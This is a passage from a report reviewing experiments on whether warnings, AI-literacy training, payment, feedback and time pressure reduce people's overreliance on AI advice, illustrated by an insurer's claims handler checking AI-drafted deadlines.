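Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference, and an exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers. But the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong, because Kim and colleagues had placed them at random. In the first-person group, people were right about as often when the answer was hedged (75.7%) as when it was not (73.6%). The hedges seem to have made people warier of everything the AI produced, which improves accuracy when the AI is wrong half the time. As the last row of the table shows, the hedges only brought people roughly back to the accuracy they would have had with no AI.

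This is one of the few experiments that observed checking directly, but the results are unclear. People in the first-person group said they had searched the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others, yet the log showed no increase in clicks on the AI's cited sources. Across the three groups with AI, participants said they had read the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, while the log recorded a click for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

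The strength of the wording matters too. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had people choose between relying on a model's answer to a trivia question and looking it up. Only 4% relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", but 68% relied on "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% on "I am certain it's". These differences are far larger than any Kim and colleagues found. A hedge may have much less effect at work, where staff would usually see it at the top of a full paragraph with sources, and where looking something up is not one of two buttons in front of them.

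First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again. An employer who has just bought the system may not want that, even if the reluctance is justified.

### Signals about a particular case

A case-specific warning should do better than any of these, because it can separate the answers that need checking from those that don't. Bo and colleagues tested one common design, which colours the words the model was least sure of. They used red for very uncertain words and pink for slightly uncertain ones. On the logic questions, people who saw the colours rejected more bad advice than people with no warning (62% against 44%). They also took less of the good advice (52% against 66%), though this drop was not statistically significant.

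Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. The table below assumes their rates are accurate and applies them to 100 disagreements between a person and an AI, showing how often the person would correctly accept or reject the AI's advice.

| | AI's advice is good in 50 of 100 | AI's advice is good in 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 55 | 62 |
| Disclaimer | 64 | 68 |
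| Highlighting | 57 | 54 |

Highlighting is slightly ahead when half the advice is bad but well behind when only a fifth is. People might behave differently with a better AI. But an organisation that tested highlighting on questions chosen to make the model fail could approve it and then find that it made staff worse at their ordinary work. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a guide for product teams, lists both disclaimers and highlighting as options, but cautions that many such measures can backfire, so teams need to test them on users.

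Part of the trouble is that the colours marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability when generating them, and a low-probability word doesn't necessarily make a claim likely to be false. A model can assign a high probability to "60 days" when that figure is wrong, and a low probability to a correct word because a synonym would fit equally well. Participants knew that red meant uncertain, but not how the researchers had calculated the uncertainty.

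Even a good estimate of uncertainty can mislead people who don't know how to combine it with their own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave more than 225 radiologists chest X-rays to assess with an AI tool that reported the probability of disease. On its own, the tool was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that on average the radiologists became no more accurate with the tool. They improved when it gave a confident prediction, especially that nothing was wrong, but did worse than without AI when its prediction was uncertain.

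Moehring gives two reasons. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall, and they treated its assessment as independent of their own, even though both were based on the same X-ray. The second mistake can do harm, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, and a faint shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four, from 1 to 9 up to 4 to 9, or about 31%. The AI's estimate, based on the same shadow, is also 31%. A radiologist who treats that estimate as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 9, or 64%, and wrongly concludes that the patient probably has pneumonia.

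The AI here was a classifier, which sorts images into categories, and Moehring cautions that ideal use of a generative tool is harder to define. The finding probably applies best to staff who must make a judgement from the same material as the AI. An underwriter who reads a claimant's statement and then an AI summary marked "moderate confidence" is in much the same position as the radiologist. The claims handler is better off because, if the assistant marks "60 days" as doubtful, she can check the policy instead of weighing the doubt against her own hunch.

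In a separate experiment that Moehring described to Krass, fact-checkers sometimes overruled an AI even when it put the chance of a statement being true at 95%. On the cases where the AI was most confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, mostly because they were overconfident in their own knowledge.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports the most encouraging result for a case-specific signal. The randomised trial included 72 physicians trained in AI, although such training had not protected doctors from planted errors in an earlier trial summarised by NEJM Clinician. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the six, the researchers had inserted a serious clinical error. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also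 saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning, and the group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

That is a useful gain if it holds up, but the interval runs from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate, and the paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. The study also can't show which part worked, because every physician in the treatment group saw both the benchmark figure, a kind of general warning that was the same for every case, and the traffic light, which was specific to the case. Separating their effects would have required two more groups, one shown only the benchmark figure and one shown only the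 light. This matters to employers because running three more models on every answer is more expensive than adding a line about the tool's accuracy, which costs almost nothing.

Another limitation is that the researchers planted the errors, and other models may find planted errors easier to spot than errors that language models tend to share. If all three models had learned the same outdated dosage, the light would be green. They also couldn't help the claims handler unless the insurer gave them the current policy, because without it they couldn't detect that "60 days" was wrong.

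### Months of use, a full queue and a real customer

None of these experiments lasted long enough for people to get used to the warning. Kıyak's students assessed three cases, Bo's participants answered four questions, Kim's saw four hedges and the physicians worked through six cases. The insurer's handlers would see the same disclaimer on 1,000 drafts in a month. Bo and colleagues expect their disclaimer to work best on new users and in short sessions, so their result is better read as an upper limit on the long-term effect. The medical students may be more like long-term users, because their warning closely resembled the one ChatGPT shows, and any student who used ChatGPT had probably stopped noticing it long before the trial.

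For a case-specific signal, the share of errors in an experiment matters as much as the experiment's length. The insurer's noisy flag is correct about one time in six on the firm's own drafts. In a trial where half the answers were wrong, it would be correct four times in five, and participants would have good reason to heed it. The physicians' trial had errors in three of its six cases, which gave its traffic light close to the best possible conditions. On a ward or in an office where errors are rare, the light could give far more false alarms. Six cases are also too few for anyone to learn to ignore it.

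Participants also had little else to do. Those in Kim's study spent about two minutes on each question, with no backlog and no other tasks. A warning that works on someone with one task may fail on someone with several, as it did with some of the busier students in the simulated chemical plant. Testing this would require varying the workload and the warning in the same experiment, which none of those described here did.

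The stakes were also small. Bo's participants received $1.28 plus up to 26 cents for correct answers, and the average bonus was 7 cents. Peters and Scharlau gave €40 to each of the three best performers in their laboratory experiments. Low stakes presumably make people careless, but being in an experiment may make them careful, and Bo and colleagues suspect that some of their participants guessed that the study was about how much they relied on the AI. There is no good way to tell which effect was stronger, and a claims handler has different reasons to be careful or careless.

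## Experiments on training

The claims handler can learn from a warning that a draft may be wrong, but she also needs to know which errors are likely and how to check for them. Employers try to teach this in courses usually called AI literacy training. The content of these courses varies widely, and experiments support some kinds much better than others.

A course could teach her facts about AI, such as that a language model produces likely-sounding text and can invent a deadline. It could give her practice in checking a stack of drafts against the current policy, with a trainer who goes through what she found. It could expose her to the assistant's failures by letting her approve a wrong deadline in an exercise and then showing her the mistake. Or it could teach her where this particular assistant fails, for example that it often takes deadlines from an old policy but seldom misstates what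 the policy covers. An employer can buy a ready-made lecture on the facts, but somebody has to test the assistant on the firm's own work before anyone can teach where it fails.

Most courses mix these, so a trial of a whole course rarely shows which part helped.

### Doctors who had taken the course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 in which trained doctors still fell for planted errors. The 44 physicians recruited had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, also required hands-on practice in prompting and in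 evaluating content.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual reference sources. Half the doctors, chosen at random, were given unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The registration describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says a trained doctor should be able to identify them. Three physicians graded the diagnoses each doctor considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the doctor was in.

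Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and doctors who had access to advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). The second group put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the first group. The errors probably did more damage in the faulty cases than these averages suggest. If the scores cover all six cases and the errors did harm only in the three that contained them, the doctors lost about 28 points on those three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors probably never saw the errors.

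The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to bad advice. It can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, because both groups had taken the training and the trial compared only good advice with bad. If, for example, untrained doctors would have lost 25 points to the same errors, the course would have prevented 11 points of that loss, which most hospitals would consider worth having. To measure the effect of training, researchers would also need to test untrained doctors, some with good advice and some with bad.

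Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, have raised a different objection, which is that wrong information from any source has a similar effect. A doctor who receives a mistaken laboratory result or a confident but wrong opinion from a colleague will also do worse. Automation bias is specific to machines, so a test for it would need a third group that received the same errors from a person.

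The objection seems right about the label. It matters less to a hospital that only wants to know whether wrong advice gets through, but it affects what a course should teach. If plausible wrong information from anyone can mislead doctors, an hour on how language models work may help them less than an hour on testing a diagnosis against evidence the adviser hasn't already interpreted.

Trained doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial in Pakistan, in which 58 trained physicians completed similar cases with or without a language model. Doctors with the model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it, but the model on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it. The preprint concludes that AI education is critical, but every doctor in the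 trial had received it, so the trial could not measure whether the training helped.

Training also left these doctors room to improve. In the trial described earlier, a traffic light beside each recommendation raised the scores of similarly trained physicians, which suggests that they could catch more errors once they knew where to look.

### A few minutes of facts

A short text on how ChatGPT works and what its limits are is the easiest form of AI literacy training to provide. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested one on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. One group read a general introduction to ChatGPT, and the other read the same introduction plus sections on how the model predicts text, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The longer text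 took about four minutes to read.

All the pupils then attempted eight maths puzzles from a competition for younger children. Each puzzle came with ChatGPT's recommended answer, which was wrong for four of the eight. Pupils could accept the answer or choose one of four others.

| | Longer text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted wrong advice | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right advice | 36.8% | 19.1% |

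Across the two groups combined, pupils adopted wrong advice 52.1% of the time. Among those who read the longer text, the drop in over-reliance was not statistically significant, but the rise in under-reliance was (p = 0.025).

With so few pupils, though, the study could easily have missed a useful effect. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval from about 27 points less overreliance to 13 points more. Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text. That is reasonable when studying how the text affects people who read it, but an employer who emails such a text to staff can't exclude those who skim it.

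If the averages are accurate, the longer text did more harm than good. Pupils who read only the introduction made the right choice about the advice 62.5% of the time, compared with about 57% for those who read the longer text. If pupils accepted good advice and rejected bad advice at the same rates with a tool that was right in eight cases out of ten, the gap would widen to 73.5% against 61%, because there would be more good advice to reject.

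Rejecting bad advice didn't help the pupils much either. They turned down ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times and then solved the puzzle in only 22 of those cases, or 32%. Guessing among the four remaining options would have been right 25% of the time.

Thinking for longer also had mixed results. Pupils who spent more time on a recommendation were more likely to reject it, whether it was right or wrong. Perhaps the extra time mostly let them talk themselves out of the advice, though pupils who already distrusted an answer may also have taken longer over it.

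Short texts have worked better in other experiments. Puppart and Aru cite one by Morrill and Noetel (2023), in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and under-reliance, and one by Chiang and Yin (2021), in which a brief caution reduced overreliance. Chiang and Yin's caution was that the AI performed worse on data unlike what it had seen before. Unlike a general account of how ChatGPT works, this gives readers a reason to doubt some answers more than others. Puppart and Aru suggest that future lessons should also describe the tasks on which the model is reliable.

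*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a more engaging lesson, in which participants learned about language models by playing the part of one in training. Afterwards they rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group rated its own (55.2 against 51.4), while trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. These results also leave it uncertain whether participants would go on to check a deadline.

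### Learning to use the tool well

Much workplace training teaches people to get more out of AI and adds a few cautions. The best-known test of such training was run at Boston Consulting Group in 2023, with 758 consultants using GPT-4. About half of them worked on a business problem the researchers designed so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. These consultants had to read interview notes and financial data from a fictitious clothing company and decide, for example, which of its brands the chief executive should invest in.

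Some of those with GPT-4 first took a training session of about 30 minutes. Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023), in *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, describe it as a "tell, show, and do" course: consultants heard about good practice, saw it applied to an example and then tried it on a task they had just done unaided. The course also covered the pitfalls of using GPT-4 for problem solving, showed an example of its reasoning going wrong and cautioned against relying on it heavily for such work. The journal version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gives these results:

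| | GPT-4 with training | GPT-4 only | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the right answer | 60% | 71% | 84% |
| Average time | 26 minutes | 31 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Coherence of the answer | 7.3 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The training clearly didn't protect people, since those who had it were still far less accurate than those with no AI. It may also have made them less accurate, but that is less certain. Candelon and colleagues say the trained group did "considerably worse" than untrained GPT-4 users. But a rough calculation from the percentages and group sizes, without the study's statistical controls, gives a range from 23 percentage points worse to 1 point better.

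Candelon and colleagues suspect that the session made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. The other two rows of the table would fit that, because the trained consultants finished sooner and wrote more coherent answers that were less often right. These results would also fit a simpler explanation, that people who have just learned to get good material out of a tool may use more of what it produces, including a well-argued case for the wrong brand. Most of the session was about working effectively with GPT-4, and among the other half of the consultants, who were given creative tasks, those with training did slightly better work than those without.

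The consultants had more at stake than participants in most of the experiments on warnings, who were offered small bonuses. The consultants' results counted towards their annual bonuses, and the company named the top 20% to their managers. A lack of motivation is therefore unlikely to explain the errors.

The journal published the study in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), but the data are from 2023. Current models would probably solve the clothing company's problem, so these percentages are not a sound basis for estimating how often consultants go wrong today. The finding that a short caution did not stop people accepting a persuasive answer is more likely to still hold, because it depends less on which problems the model gets wrong.

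A Finnish study gives the overconfidence explanation some indirect support. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes how about 500 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, half of them using AI. They then estimated how well they had done, with extra pay for accurate estimates. The AI users did better than the others but overestimated their results, and those who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated more. Most of the AI users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question.

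The researchers did not teach anyone AI literacy, so the finding doesn't show that a course makes people overconfident. People who think highly of their abilities may simply overrate both their AI skills and their test results. The finding still gives employers a reason not to exempt self-described expert users from checks.

This result is compatible with that of He and colleagues, whose overconfident participants relied on AI too little, because the two studies measured confidence in different things. People who overrate their own reasoning tend to reject advice that conflicts with it, whereas people who overrate what they and the AI have produced together have no such conflict and are more likely to send the draft.

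### Practice in questioning answers

The more encouraging evidence comes from younger pupils in a French school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-hour workshop for 13- to 15-year-olds. It covered some facts about how language models work and fail, but the pupils also discussed faulty answers as a class. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if needed.

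Two days later, the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils didn't know that half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and so tended to produce vague or incomplete answers.

Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who had not attended. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. The workshop pupils' verdicts on whether an answer was correct also depended more on the quality of the prompt, which Clerc and colleagues interpret as better judgement. Their final answers scored slightly higher, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

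Unlike the Estonian pupils, those who took the workshop did not become noticeably more suspicious of good prompts. They accepted 74.4% of them, compared with 79.2% among pupils without the workshop, a difference that could easily be chance. When pupils without the workshop replaced a good prompt, their answers were about four points worse than when they used it, but the workshop pupils' answers were no worse. If that result is sound, practice helps people partly by making unnecessary doubt less harmful, since they know what to do next.

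But this was not a randomised trial. The timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, so one group may have contained better science pupils or had a better teacher. The analysis allowed for repeated answers from the same pupil but not for pupils sharing a class, which probably makes the results look more precise than they are. Clerc and colleagues analysed 116 of the 162 pupils who started, leaving out 27 who attended the workshop but missed the test and 19 who didn't finish. Most of the losses they describe were from the workshop group, and the pupils who stayed may have been more diligent.

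The measure of judgement is also limited because it covered only cases where a pupil had accepted the suggested prompt. Workshop pupils accepted fewer of the poor prompts, so the two groups were not judging quite the same selection of answers. The workshop group did better on a separate measure of how well pupils told good prompts from poor ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop may have made pupils more likely to act on their doubts rather than much better at knowing when to doubt.

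To act on a doubt, the claims handler would have to open the policy and check. The pupils only asked the chatbot another question, and the workshop did not try to teach them to check facts against outside sources. The faults also differed, because a vague answer about photosynthesis looks incomplete, whereas nothing about "60 days" suggests to the claims handler that something is missing.

In the study, pupils' ratings of their own trust in AI, their understanding of it and their general study habits were barely related to how they behaved or scored. Their handling of bad answers was more informative, and an employer assessing staff could observe that in training as easily as a school can.

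*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise for 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, they ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy rose in 65 students and fell in 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they knew that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was for the better. The 26 whose accuracy fell could compare their two rankings and see how the chatbot had led them away from a better answer. There was no group without the lecture, so its effect is unknown.

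### Seeing the tool fail and knowing where it fails

In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used older automation to test whether seeing a system fail during training affects people differently from only hearing that it can fail. They had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. All of them knew the aid could be wrong, but only some saw it make mistakes in training. Those people later looked up more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses, although still not all of it.

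This is among the most direct evidence for any form of training, because the researchers recorded what people looked up before they acted. Participants who followed a false diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least, though some who checked too little did not follow one. Because the experiment had so few participants and so few wrong diagnoses, it is better evidence about checking than about how many errors training prevents.

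The Boston consultants also saw an example of failure, but it didn't protect them. This may be because they watched GPT-4 make a mistake that someone had already identified, whereas Bahner's trainees experienced failures while operating the system themselves. If so, the handler will learn more from approving a wrong deadline in an exercise than from seeing one on a slide. This is a guess, because no experiment here has compared the two methods with a language model, but an employer could test it in an afternoon.

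Flawless demonstrations may have the opposite effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. The experiment had no group that began with mistakes, so it can't show how much the flawless start contributed, but suppliers usually introduce products to new users in a similar way.

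An exercise with too many errors can mislead trainees about how often real drafts contain them. If half the practice drafts contain errors, the handler may expect the same of her real drafts, when the true share is one in 20. She would then waste time and discard good work until she learned the real rate from experience. A trainer can plant extra errors to give people enough practice, but should tell them the real rate afterwards.

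Teaching people where a tool fails avoids some of this, because it gives them a reason to accept more of its other output. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people short descriptions of how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. The 225 participants used AI advice to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them notice when the AI was wrong and by leading them to rely on it more where it was accurate, and few other measures have done both.

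The insurer's figures show why such a description could be so useful. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 drafts mention a deadline, and that those 200 contain 40 of the 50 errors. At 10 minutes a check, a handler who checks only those drafts spends 50 minutes for each error she finds, a quarter of the time needed when checking everything and slightly less than with the noisy flag. She also knows which clause to look up. If that cuts each check to five minutes, she spends 25 minutes for each error she finds, which is less than the 30 minutes she loses when an error gets through. The training would then have helped her about as much as a better warning system.

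The Boston training does not necessarily count against this, although it too told people where the tool was weak. It warned them that GPT-4 was unreliable at business problem solving, which was their whole task, so the warning gave them no reason to doubt one answer more than another. Cabrera's participants learned about recognisable groups of cases within a task, so they could treat one case differently from the next.

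Descriptions of this kind have two drawbacks. The other 10 errors are in the 800 drafts that don't mention a deadline, and a handler who has learned to concentrate on deadlines may read those drafts less carefully. The description also goes out of date when the supplier replaces the model. The new model may get deadlines right but make mistakes about excluded damage, and a handler trained on the old description would still be concentrating on deadlines.

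### How long the lessons last, and for whom

Nobody has shown that any of these lessons about AI lasts for months. The Estonian pupils and the consultants went straight from their training to the task. Among the AI courses tested against no course, the French workshop had the longest gap between training and test, at two days. Firms that repeat phishing training every year have had longer to find out whether its lessons last in ordinary work, but equivalent trials for AI output have yet to appear.

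Staff will probably retain some parts of training better than others. They can easily remember a fact such as "chatbots invent sources" without acting on it. A handler might keep up the habit of opening the policy before approving a deadline if she found an error every week or two. If she found nothing for three months, the habit would be harder to keep because skipping the check could feel harmless. She may also remember exactly where the tool fails after that information is out of date.

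Subject knowledge seems to help people notice AI errors, but it doesn't ensure that they look for them. In the mammogram experiment, the most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. That was still more than twice the share of the least experienced. At Boston Consulting Group, even the consultants who had done best on an earlier task without AI did 17% worse on the business problem when they used GPT-4.

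This matters because many of the participants were novices at the task. A pupil who rejects a wrong answer to a puzzle may be unable to find the right one, while an experienced handler can look up a deadline in a minute. A lesson that only made pupils suspicious could therefore help experienced handlers more than it helped the pupils. A new handler would be more like the pupils, and might gain more from a day with the policy documents than from a day of training on AI.

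On present evidence, an employer with only two hours of training per person should spend most of that time on drafts from its own AI assistant. Trainees could check some drafts against the current policy, find out which errors they had approved, and then learn which kinds of draft most often contain errors. This is an inference from several small experiments on other people and other tasks, and nobody has tested the whole combination. It still has better support than spending the two hours on how language models work, or on prompting with a caution at the end. The employer would need to revise the course whenever the supplier changed the model, which now happens several times a year for some tools.

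## Experiments on incentives, time pressure and accountability

A handler who knows that the assistant gets deadlines wrong, and where to look them up, still has to make the effort to check. Experimenters have tried to influence whether people check by paying them for correct answers, giving them less time, or holding them accountable for their decisions. Payment has the clearest support in recent experiments with chatbots, but the experiment with the most encouraging result combined it with immediate feedback, which few jobs provide.

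### Payment with feedback

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People could choose to consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

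In the first study, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory, some with a chatbot and some without. Those without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, although they consulted it on only about half the puzzles. When they consulted it, they accepted 79.8% of its wrong answers.

Study 3 tested whether a bonus and immediate feedback would make people more careful. Of the 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The others received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

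| | Neither | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the chatbot's right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved a puzzle with no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows cover only the puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot. On these, payment and feedback reduced both overreliance and under-reliance, which few of the warnings or courses did. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on the chatbot being wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a tool that was right 95% of the time, they would respond correctly to its advice in about 90% of cases with payment and feedback, compared with 84% without. But even with payment and feedback, they accepted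 more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers.

The last row suggests that much of the benefit had little to do with AI. Payment and feedback helped at least as much on the one puzzle that people solved without the chatbot. Participants probably thought harder about every puzzle, or learned from being marked wrong to distrust the tempting answer.

Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so they can't tell which of the two mattered. Payment gives people a reason to check, and feedback shows them that the chatbot makes mistakes and perhaps what kind. An employer can use either only if someone knows the right answer. The claims handler seldom hears about a wrong deadline, so a bonus based on complaints would be a much weaker incentive than 20 cents for every correct answer, and she would learn much less from it.

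### Payment when the advice is wrong by design

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, offered participants payment but apparently no feedback. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer, which many experiments don't allow. That option matters at work, where it is often best to hold back a draft that nobody can confirm and ask someone.

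The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the chatbot they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always make up an answer. This helps to separate deference from learning. People who consult an AI that is usually right may say "I don't know" less often because they have learned more. Here the advice taught them almost nothing true, so those who stopped saying "I don't know" had deferred to the AI.

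In the first two experiments, which involved no stakes, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could consult the AI.

Study 3 added stakes for some of its 843 participants. They gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They saw a reminder of this at every question.

| | Said "I don't know" | Answered correctly |
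|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, stakes | 41% | 27% |
| AI, no stakes | 2% | 11% |
| AI, stakes | 8% | 16% |

Marcoccia and colleagues found that stakes raised "I don't know" answers by about as much with AI (6 percentage points) as without it (9 points). They had predicted the increase, but expected AI to weaken it. However, people with AI gave so few of these answers without stakes that adding stakes left most of the gap in place.

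Under this payment rule, people lost nothing by declining a question, and an answer was worth giving only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. If the percentages in the table are shares of all six questions, people with AI and stakes answered about 76% of them wrong and lost an average of 6 cents per question, while people with stakes but no AI answered about 32% wrong and lost an average of half a cent.

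Part of the improvement in accuracy probably came from people consulting the AI less often, since stakes reduced requests from an average of 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. But some people must also have disregarded advice they were shown, because stakes still raised correct answers from 7% to 14% in Study 4, where the AI's answer appeared automatically.

Stakes did little to lower people's confidence. In Study 2, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. Without stakes, the average was 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. With stakes, the average for people with AI was 73.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people with AI evidently thought they had an answer worth giving, so they had little reason to check it or to decline to answer, even for money.

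People may have had good reason to defer to the AI, since someone who has usually found chatbots right about films can reasonably accept what one says about a uniform. The design shows that people deferred when it harmed them, but not that they would have been wiser to distrust chatbots in general. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the advice is usually right. They also found that newer models often answered five of the six questions correctly, so the error rate in these experiments should not be used to estimate that of current tools.

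The design also can't detect under-reliance. None of the advice was good, so a payment that made people reject all of it would have looked like a complete success. Shaw and Nave's experiment is more informative because their chatbot was right about half the time. Their combination of payment and feedback also raised correct answers by more (15 points when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 5 to 7 points for Marcoccia's payment). Feedback may account for some of that difference, but the type of task may matter too, because people can solve a puzzle by thinking harder but can't recall the colour of a uniform they never noticed.

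### Thirty seconds per puzzle

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave 228 of 485 participants 30 seconds for each puzzle and let the rest take as long as they liked. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit reduced the share who were right from 46.9% to 32.6%. On the puzzles where the chatbot was available, it reduced the share from 51.9% to 38.9%.

The time limit had no clear effect on how well people distinguished good advice from bad. When they consulted the chatbot without a limit, they accepted 80.3% of its right answers and 74.6% of its wrong ones. With the limit, they accepted 67.4% of its right answers and 72.3% of its wrong ones. The change in how well they told the two apart was not statistically significant (p = 0.102), even though people under the limit accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Some of them may also have read a right answer and then run out of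 time to enter it.

Deadlines may still matter despite this result. The participants had no document to consult, so they could check an answer only by solving the puzzle themselves, and even with unlimited time they accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers. They were doing little checking that a deadline could reduce. An experienced handler who normally opens the policy does more checking, and that step is easy to skip when she is behind.

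A countdown also differs from a full queue because it applies equally to every puzzle and leaves nothing else to do with the time saved, whereas the handler can spend five minutes on one draft and five seconds on the next. In the simulated chemical plant, competing work did more harm than slower checks. It may also do more harm than a short time limit, although nobody has yet tested this with a chatbot.

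The study does show why people under pressure might rely on the tool. When the chatbot was right, people who used it for at least two puzzles solved 71.3% under the time limit. People who used it once or never solved 34.0% of the puzzles for which it was available. If a tool is usually right and there is no time to check, accepting its answer is sensible. An employer who sets deadlines that leave no time to check is in effect choosing to accept the tool's errors.

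### Less effort with a better tool

People may also put in less effort because the AI has improved, even if their pay stays the same. In Dell'Acqua's model, from *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, this can make the person and AI together less accurate. In a simplified version with invented figures, a recruiter can always reach the right decision by studying an application closely, but she dislikes the effort as much as a 20% risk of being wrong. If her AI tool is right 75% of the time, trusting it carries a 25% risk, so she studies every application and gets them all right. If the tool is right 85% of the time, the risk is only 15%, so she accepts all its recommendations and gets 85% right.

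To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, which averaged $40.25 an hour, and added a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and judged only whether the candidate was good enough at maths for an interview. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how well each candidate had done in maths. Some recruiters had no AI, and others had a tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always. They knew how accurate their tool was, and received feedback on only the first 12 applications.

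Recruiters with the 75% tool spent longer on the applications than those with the 85% tool and were less likely to simply accept the tool's recommendation. Dell'Acqua also reports that they judged the candidates more accurately, an effect driven by the more experienced recruiters.

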